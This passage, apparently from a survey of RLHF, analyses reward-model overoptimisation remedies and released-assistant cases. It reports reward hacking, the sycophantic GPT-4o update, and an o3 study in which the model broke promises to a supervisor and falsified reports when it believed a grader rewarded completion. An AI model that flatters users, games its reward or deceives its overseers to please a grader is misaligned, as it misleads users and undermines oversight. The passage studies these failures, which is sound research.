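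With best-of-N sampling and 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles using the minimum and variance-penalised rules showed no overoptimisation up to N = 12,500, even with a quarter of the labels flipped. The ensembles' final true reward was up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. Because these percentages compare final rewards, they include both any increase in peak reward and the later decline that the ensembles avoided.

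Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a weak penalty (η = 100) stopped it without noticeably lowering performance, whereas a single reward model needed a stronger penalty (η = 5) that did lower performance. With noisy labels, the variance between the ensemble members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimised their mean, but only by about 20% under a variance penalty with c = 0.1. The variance penalty kept the policy away from responses on which the members disagreed.

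Increasing the ensemble from three members to four brought a noticeable gain, but adding a fifth helped little. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) further reduced the computing resources needed by putting three output layers on one shared network. With a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, the shared network reached a true reward similar to that of three separate models.

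### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a few months after Coste and colleagues' paper. They pretrained a T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out data the 25 models had nearly the same accuracy, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time on both dialogue and Reddit summaries.

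The minimum score across an ensemble of reward models means little if each model has its own zero point. Before combining the models, Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on (r̂(y_w) + r̂(y_l))², which centres each pair of scores on zero.

Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-64 sampling on Reddit summaries, responses chosen by a single reward model beat the reference policy's 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging the scores of five models raised this to 87.3% when the models differed only in fine-tuning and 90% when they differed in pretraining. Using the minimum score was generally worse than the alternatives, although it did slightly better than the mean for smaller models on this task.

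Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated those results with a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data. When they used PaLM 2 instead, they found more overoptimisation under reinforcement learning. PaLM 2 had not been trained on that data, so it was less likely to share the reward models' errors.

They then identified five habits that policies acquired even when trained against the best kind of ensemble:

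- Assistants put about half of their answers in list form, compared with 8% of answers in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The longest sequence that those summaries shared with the original post also doubled.
- Summaries of news articles, trained for factual accuracy, became much shorter.
- The same news summaries left out numbers.

Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so the variance between members did not reveal them. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

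*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem that explains both the benefit of ensembles and its limit. Suppose each member's score is a common average r̄ plus an independent deviation. Averaging n members shrinks the deviation in proportion to 1/√n. The true reward of the optimal KL-regularised policy for the ensemble then approaches, at the same rate, that of the policy optimised for r̄. A large ensemble is therefore nearly as good as knowing the true reward if r̄ equals it, but if r̄ overrates lists, adding members only reproduces that preference more exactly.

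The theorem doesn't explain why five members are enough in practice. Its constant can be as large as η · e^(2ηR), where R is the largest absolute reward. For R = 1, this is 7.4 at η = 1 and about 110,000 at η = 5. Going from one member to five divides the bound by only 2.2.

The common average can also include chance errors in the data. In the three-armed example, arm 3 wins its only comparison, so if all the members train on the same comparisons, they all rank it first. Using different seeds shows where networks extrapolate differently from the same labels, but not where the labels are misleading by chance. PEPO has some protection against this because it trains each of its policies on separate comparisons.

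### A penalty derived from a distribution over rewards

Coste and colleagues chose c by trial. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues derived all three rules from one formula in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (June 2026). They replace the single score for each response with a probability distribution p over its possible rewards. This distribution can come from an ensemble or from a Bayesian output layer, which gives each response a mean and a variance.

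Imagine an adversary who may swap p for a less favourable distribution Q but must pay (1/η) · KL(Q ‖ p) for doing so. The lowest total the adversary can reach is

r̃ = −(1/η) · log E_p[e^(−ηr)].

The calculation is the same as for the optimal policy in the first section, but with the sign of the reward reversed. The adversary's best Q is p reweighted by e^(−ηr), which shifts probability towards low rewards. r̃ approaches the mean as η tends to zero and the minimum as η grows without limit. If p is Gaussian, r̃ equals the mean minus η/2 times the variance, which is the variance penalty with c = η/2.

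Suppose eight of ten members give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44:

| η | Exact formula | Variance penalty with c = η/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 5 | −0.68 | −2.20 |
| 100 | −0.98 | −70.6 |

For large η, the variance penalty gives a score far below any member's score, which no distribution over the members' scores could justify. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the penalty for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score. With five members, however, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%.

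Hahami and colleagues use the same η for the adversary as for the policy to simplify their derivation, though they say this is not necessary. The resulting formula fits the earlier experiments poorly. Coste and colleagues' weak KL penalty corresponds to η = 100, for which the formula prescribes c = 50, yet a value of 0.1 restrained the disagreement between ensemble members. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen c may compensate for badly calibrated variances. Their paper is purely theoretical and does not test whether the prescribed weight would help or would stop the policy from learning.

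The formula also has an optimistic counterpart, (1/η) · log E_p[e^(ηr)], which raises the score of an uncertain response. Hahami and colleagues obtain it by treating e^(ηr) as the likelihood that a response is optimal and averaging over p. A developer who wants the highest expected reward would use the mean. Uncertainty therefore justifies pessimism only if the developer also wants to guard against the worst plausible case, which makes sense when p is itself untrustworthy.

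### Penalising unfamiliar responses in best-of-N

An ensemble can miss an unfamiliar response on which all its members agree. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, try to detect unfamiliarity directly. Their method adapts a technique for encouraging exploration, in which a learner receives a bonus for situations it predicts badly. *Caution* turns the bonus into a penalty:

1. Take a trained reward model and record the hidden states that one of its inner layers produces for ordinary responses from the reference policy.
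2. Train a small second network to predict those hidden states.
3. For each of N new responses, measure the squared prediction error.
4. Subtract a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and return the response with the highest result.

Step 2 needs prompts but no human labels. The second network predicts well on responses like those in its training data, so a large error suggests that the response is also unlike those the reward model was trained on.

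Yu and colleagues tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and an open reward model. They trained the second network only on prompts from GSM8K, then applied it to two harder benchmarks as well. The true reward was the correctness of the final answer. Each cell gives the peak accuracy over all values of N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

| Task | Reward model only | Reward model with caution | Caution penalty only |
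|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution raised peak accuracy by 3.3 percentage points and reduced the later fall from 7.7 points to 1.5. Yu and colleagues also quote a 15.5% improvement, but that figure compares caution's peak with the reward model's final accuracy, which was its low point. At N = 512 for both methods, the relative improvement is 13%.

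The last column gives results for choosing the most familiar response and ignoring the reward model. This did almost as well as combining the two on GSM8K, and better on the other tasks. The reward model therefore contributed little at large N, and much of the success came from preferring typical answers. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That solution also ignored the instruction to put the final number in a set format, so some of the gain may come from a preference for correctly formatted answers, which would matter less on open-ended questions.

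Typicality is only a proxy for reliability, so the penalty would lower the score of an excellent but unusual answer and would not help when the reward model overrates a common one.

What the predictor was trained to predict mattered more than how accurately it did so. Final accuracy on GSM8K never exceeded 74.9% when the predictor was trained to match the outputs of a randomly initialised network, as in the original exploration technique. Larger predictors roughly halved the training error but gave final accuracies of 78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for smaller ones. A predictor that is too capable also reconstructs unfamiliar responses well, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

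Yu and colleagues prove a theorem for a simplified setting in which responses are vectors and the true reward is linear. Under strong conditions on the reward model and both networks, caution's expected advantage over best-of-N grows at least as fast as √log N, and its shortfall from the best of the N responses becomes a negligible fraction of the best reward. The theorem shows that the idea can work, but doesn't guarantee that it will for a language model. Yu and colleagues consider rejection sampling with a χ² penalty too conservative, because it restricts movement towards all rare responses alike. Their main experiment doesn't include that method, so it doesn't show which is better.

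### Restraining the reward model's hidden states

Other remedies change how the reward model is trained. Iterative data smoothing softens the labels, and *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to the loss.

A typical reward model multiplies its final hidden state h, a long list of numbers, by a list of output weights W. The score is therefore

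r̂ = ‖W‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ,

where the bars denote the length of a vector and ψ is the angle between the two. Cross-entropy loss always falls a little further when the winner's lead grows. Hong and colleagues found that the length of W stayed near its starting value of 1, so the growth had to come from the hidden states. During training, the difference between the winner's and loser's hidden states grew longer on average and varied more between pairs. They argue that this spread is the main cause of what they call over-optimisation. They use the word for a reward model whose accuracy rises on familiar data but not on new prompts or responses, which is closer to overfitting.

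Their regulariser, *batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation*, adds a multiple of

(average score of all responses in the batch)²

to the loss. They trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, an open gold model with 8 billion parameters, and tested them on new prompts and on responses from four language models absent from the training data. New response styles were the harder test. For an ordinary reward model, the rank correlation with the gold scores was 0.705 on new prompts and 0.587 when the responses also came from new models. The regularised models agreed best with the gold model in every test, and their hidden states had a narrower spread of lengths.

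The experiments support the claim that the regulariser works more strongly than they support the explanation for it. As Hong and colleagues predicted, a loss that deliberately widens the score gap between preferred and rejected responses did worse than ordinary training. But dividing out the size of the scores, which should remove the problem entirely if the explanation is right, did worse in every test.

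The published formula doesn't penalise extreme scores as they describe, either. A pair scored +10 and −10 adds nothing to the average, just like a pair scored +1 and −1. They compute the gradient as though each score had been squared separately. As written, the loss mainly fixes the overall level of the scores and weakly discourages differences in level between prompts. Comparisons can't determine either of these. It is unclear why this should also shrink the spread of hidden states.

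Hong and colleagues next trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against two 3-billion-parameter reward models. With the ordinary reward model, the gold score levelled off in the second half of training, while with the regularised one it kept rising. They then repeated the comparison with 8-billion-parameter reward models and checked them on RM-Bench:

| Reward model | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
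|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| Regularised, strongest setting | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The wrong response has the more elaborate style in the hard pairs, while the right response does in the easy pairs. The regularised model seems to rely less on style, which helps on the hard pairs and hurts on the easy ones. This can still be useful for optimisation, because a policy can easily exploit a preference for style. Policies trained against the regularised model gave answers 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2. However, the ordinary model in this comparison was another group's published checkpoint, so other differences in training may have contributed.

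### Collecting new comparisons and retraining

A developer can also update the reward model as the policy changes. In each round of *iterated RLHF*, the current policy writes new pairs of responses, judges label them, and the developer retrains the reward model and optimises a policy against it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested what to carry from one round to the next:

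| Component | Options tested |
|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round only; all rounds together; a fixed-size sample from all rounds |
| Reward model | Latest only; mean or minimum of all rounds' models; one model with averaged parameters |
| Starting policy | Latest policy; a blend of the latest policy and its own starting point; the original reference policy |

The experiments ran for four rounds, each supplying comparisons for 1,000 prompts. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model as judge, a 410-million-parameter policy, and reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. The KL penalty was very weak (η = 10,000), and most set-ups were run with eight random seeds.

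Keeping all the comparisons and restarting from the reference policy worked best. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive under all three ways of combining the data. Using all the comparisons gave the highest scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

Part of that advantage comes from having more data, because the combined dataset was four times as large by the fourth round. Gao and colleagues' reward models were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so the step from 1,000 to 4,000 may matter more than a later fourfold increase would. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also improved substantially over the first round. This is better evidence that labels on the current policy's own responses help, because the number of comparisons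 was the same.

Combining reward models from different rounds helped little at 70 million parameters. At 160 million, taking the mean or minimum of their scores worked nearly as well as combining all the data, but it requires running every old reward model during training.

Starting from the latest policy was the worst choice. Policies trained this way overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to long optimisation making a policy's responses so similar that even a better reward model has little to select from. Blended policies improved on average, but the most badly overoptimised runs did not recover. Restarting from the reference policy avoids the problem but discards the earlier training.

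Gains faded after the third round for most methods, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every set-up. In each round, the gap between the distributions of proxy and gold scores shrank at first, then widened at high KL. New comparisons make the reward model accurate for the policy that generated the compared responses, but further optimisation moves the policy away from those responses.

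### Comparing the tests

The tests measure true reward in different ways, and not all of them separate a higher peak from a delayed fall:

| Test | True reward | Training labels | Compared at equal KL? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues, ensembles | 7B gold model | Clean, or 25% flipped | Yes for best-of-N | Higher final reward; no fall up to 8.4 nats with cautious rules |
| Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles | Larger T5 model and PaLM 2 | Human | Yes for best-of-N | Higher win rate at N = 64; some falls under reinforcement learning |
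| Yu and colleagues, caution | Correct answers | Existing reward model | Yes | Higher peak and smaller fall |
| Hong and colleagues, regulariser | 8B gold model | From the gold model | No, by training step | Continued rise instead of a plateau |
| Wolf and colleagues, retraining | 7B gold model | From the gold model | Along KL curves | Higher reward at 50 to 200 nats; smaller fall |

Only Coste and colleagues deliberately added label noise, and they flipped labels at a uniform rate. The gold models are similar in size, but the proxies range from 7 million to 3 billion parameters, so a percentage gain in one test is little guide to the gain in another. Scoring with a gold model also can't reveal that model's own biases. Eisenstein and colleagues found their policies' habits by comparing the responses with human data.

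Best-of-N gives the cleanest comparison of remedies because, if no two responses tie, its KL divergence depends only on N and not on the rule that ranks the responses. A smaller KL divergence therefore can't explain the caution penalty's results. On BigBench-Hard at N = 512, accuracy was 1.7% with the reward model and 22.1% with the caution penalty, both at a KL divergence of 5.2 nats.

KL comparisons under PPO are less reliable. Coste and colleagues estimated the divergence by averaging half the square of the log probability ratio, which is accurate only for small changes. Applied to whole responses, an estimate of 150 nats would mean a true divergence of at most √300, or about 17 nats. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest reward possible at each divergence and found that best-of-N came close to it, while PPO, DPO and GRPO fell well short. A remedy tested with PPO might therefore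 look better because it brings training closer to that maximum, even if the reward model is no harder to exploit.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues' formula allows a test without this problem. For the optimal policy at strength η, the gain in true reward equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between r\* and the weight e^(ηr̂)/Z. A researcher can score one set of reference responses with each proxy and with the gold model, then compare the proxies at equal KL without training a policy. In their experiments, fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt were usually enough. The estimate converges more slowly as η grows because it then depends on a few very high-scoring responses, which are also the most likely to be overrated.

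## What released assistants show

Researchers could test the remedies in the previous section because they had a measure of true reward. Developers of released assistants train much larger models for far more varied uses, but have no such measure. Most public evidence about overfitting and overoptimisation in these assistants comes from the developers' own reports. The developers choose which failures to describe, so the reports can't show how common the failures are.

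### InstructGPT's reward model

Ouyang and colleagues found in 2022 that InstructGPT's reward model quickly overfit when trained for more than one pass over the data, even with the comparisons grouped by prompt. Extra passes clearly worsened the validation loss, whereas changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. The team therefore trained the model for only one pass.

Overfitting as measured by validation loss does not always make responses worse. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model for only one pass because more passes worsened validation loss. When it fine-tuned the language model on contractors' sample answers, validation loss also worsened after one pass, but more passes improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings, so it trained for 16.

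Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether the reward model had learned the tastes of particular contractors. They divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on the labels from four. These models predicted the preferences of those four groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the fifth with 69.6%. The small difference suggests that little of what the models learned was specific to individuals. This check could not detect a bias common to all five groups.

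### Rising reward and falling performance in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case closer to overoptimisation. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model partly with fixed rules, such as checking whether a mathematical answer was correct, and partly with a reward model for helpfulness. In one run with this reward model, the reward kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, fell.

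They had taken precautions with the reward model's 66,000 training pairs. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times with the responses in random order, to offset any preference for the first or second position. They also made the preferred and rejected responses similar in length across the whole dataset. This removes the overall link between length and winning, but a reward model could still learn to favour long answers to some kinds of prompt and short answers to others.

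For the released model, Guo and colleagues used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. Over the whole stage, the Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029, and the score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, rose from 62.1 to 87.6. Using the preference-based rewards only briefly seems to have avoided the decline, although the rule-based rewards also contributed to these gains.

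The failed run resembles the rise and fall in experiments with a known reward, but Codeforces performance is not the true reward for helpfulness. It may have fallen because the policy exploited errors in the reward model, as Guo and colleagues believe, or because training on helpfulness weakened the policy's programming ability. The labels also came from a language model, so this run is not direct evidence about human preference data.

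### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a main model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

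OpenAI published two explanations within a week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. In the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and the use of newer data. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

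Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but such changes can still cause problems when combined. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to correct a user's mistake or agree with it, and the original reward scores the correction 0.5 higher than agreement. Two changes each reduce that lead by 0.3. At η = 5, the optimised policy corrects the user 92% of the time under the original reward, 73% after either change alone and 38% after both. These numbers are illustrative, because OpenAI did not publish its rewards or their weights.

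Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release tests did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

The user trial was a weak check on the new reward because both relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's trials also measure side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people give a thumbs-up to flattering answers, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

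Most of the changes that OpenAI announced afterwards concerned testing:

- It would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process.
- Problems with personality, reliability or deception could block a release, even when user trials looked good.
- Expert testers' impressions would carry more weight.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers who could give direct feedback.

It also planned to give long-term user satisfaction more weight when using feedback, and to revise its training and system prompt to discourage sycophancy. Neither account reports how well these measures worked.

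The case is good evidence that a change in reward signals can make a model worse, and that the worse model can reach users despite extensive testing. It is weaker evidence of overoptimisation in the strict sense, because OpenAI changed the reward itself and did not publish a curve of proxy reward against quality. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", and because it made other changes at the same time, outsiders cannot tell how much the user ratings contributed.

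### How a reward for one personality spread

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI also promised users a choice of personalities. One of these, "Nerdy", later caused a less harmful failure. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

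OpenAI compared responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score responses with these words higher. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of the words rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions.

The habit could also pass from one model to the next. OpenAI found many examples containing these words in the data for fine-tuning GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which rewarded responses become training examples, which makes the habit more common. Removing a faulty reward may not be enough if its effects have entered later training data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but it had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause.

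This is unusually direct evidence of a biased reward in a released system, because OpenAI could count the words and compare their scores. It does not show whether that reward was learned from human preferences. An unwarranted tone of confidence would be much harder to find with the same method, because no short list of words identifies it.

### Measured bias towards agreement and length

Shapira and colleagues measured the bias towards agreement in public reward models. They took factual questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken belief, either as a tentative suggestion or as a challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

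They then tested whether this difference predicts the effect of optimisation. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on prompts where the reward model favoured it and less common on the others. Because the questions had known answers, the experiment could show that the policy was becoming less accurate on some prompts. However, the reward models were public ones, not those behind ChatGPT or other commercial assistants.

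Human judgements are one source of this bias. Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Both Shapira and colleagues and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite this work, and according to Shapira and colleagues, the finding held even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the response, because they may hold the mistaken belief themselves. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt, whereas InstructGPT's contractors often judged answers to other people's prompts. This difference might help explain why the added signal favoured agreement in GPT-4o.

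A reward model can score corrections higher on average and still make a policy agree more often. Suppose there are ten equally common agreeing responses and one correction. Nine of the ten beat the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth, which is absurd, beats it only 1% of the time. The agreeing responses then score 0.09 lower than the correction on average. But if the reference policy agrees half the time, the optimised policy at η = 1 agrees 57% of the time, because it drops the absurd response and gives the other nine more often. Developers therefore need to examine the highest-scoring responses as well as the averages.

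Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the policy that would prevent this increase. It amounts to subtracting a penalty from every agreeing response:

λ = (1/η) · log(average of e^(ηr̂) over agreeing responses / average of e^(ηr̂) over corrections),

or zero if this is negative. In the example, λ is 0.30 at η = 1, and the policy goes back to agreeing half the time. The penalty prevents optimisation from adding to sycophancy but does not remove what the reference policy already had. It also requires an automatic detector of agreement with false beliefs, which a policy could learn to exploit in turn.

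Length is easier to measure than agreement, and the evidence for a bias towards longer responses is strong. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that reward models favour padding, and Reddit summaries doubled in length in tests by Eisenstein and colleagues. Longer responses are sometimes better, so greater length alone does not prove that quality has fallen.

### Why more labels can strengthen a bias

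The hurried judges in the ice example, who chose the wrong answer 62% of the time, show how a shared bias differs from random noise. Other judges might be equally inconsistent but lean towards the correct answer. The table shows how often a majority would favour the wrong answer in each case:

| Labels | Judges lean towards the wrong answer | Judges lean towards the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
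| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 11 | 80% | 20% |
| 101 | 99% | 1% |

More labels make the reward model more likely to learn the judges' bias, though they do not make the judges more biased. Shapira and colleagues' theory assumes unlimited comparisons, and the bias remains. They did not test how it changes as a real dataset grows.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because a choice between two responses can't separate better answers from merely more agreeable ones. This claim is too strong if it covers all preference data. The reward models preferred corrections on most of Shapira and colleagues' prompts, so training on comparisons can teach the difference at least some of the time. The argument is more convincing about additional labels from the same judges under the same conditions. Judges who check the facts first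 would supply different information.

### Policies that respond to beliefs about their grader

Training could have produced the failures above by reinforcing overrated responses, even if the policy had no representation of its judge. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that a sufficiently capable policy might manipulate its judge deliberately, and that their scaling laws might then no longer hold. A policy that could predict the judge's mistakes would not have to find them by trial and error.

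*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested a related tendency in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, by measuring how much the model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't show this when the grader rewards what developers want, because following the grader and following the developers then produce the same responses.

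They therefore fine-tuned two copies of the model on invented memos, articles and other documents. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewarded finishing a task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who demanded honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

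| Stage of o3's training | Grader believed to reward completion | Grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The researchers also gave the grader and other parties opposing preferences about harmless details of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader, while the way they resolved conflicts between users, OpenAI's leaders and European law changed comparatively little. The increase was less clear on some individual evaluations.

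*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the shorter account of the study by Højmark and colleagues, gives an example from outside these experiments. When a user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, a late version of the model answered 4.

Both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises, so the gaps are more informative than the individual percentages. The researchers also tried the method on three models whose preferences they already knew. It identified all three correctly on short programming tasks, but on the other three evaluations it wrongly suggested that a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

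The evidence for a trend comes from a single training run, and the versions tested had received no safety training, so they may behave differently from the released o3. The invented documents described an automatic code grader, so the result concerns graders in general and does not show that the same trend occurs with reward models trained on human preferences. The researchers also gave the model its beliefs about what the grader rewarded, so the experiment did not test whether a policy could discover a reward model's mistakes on its own.
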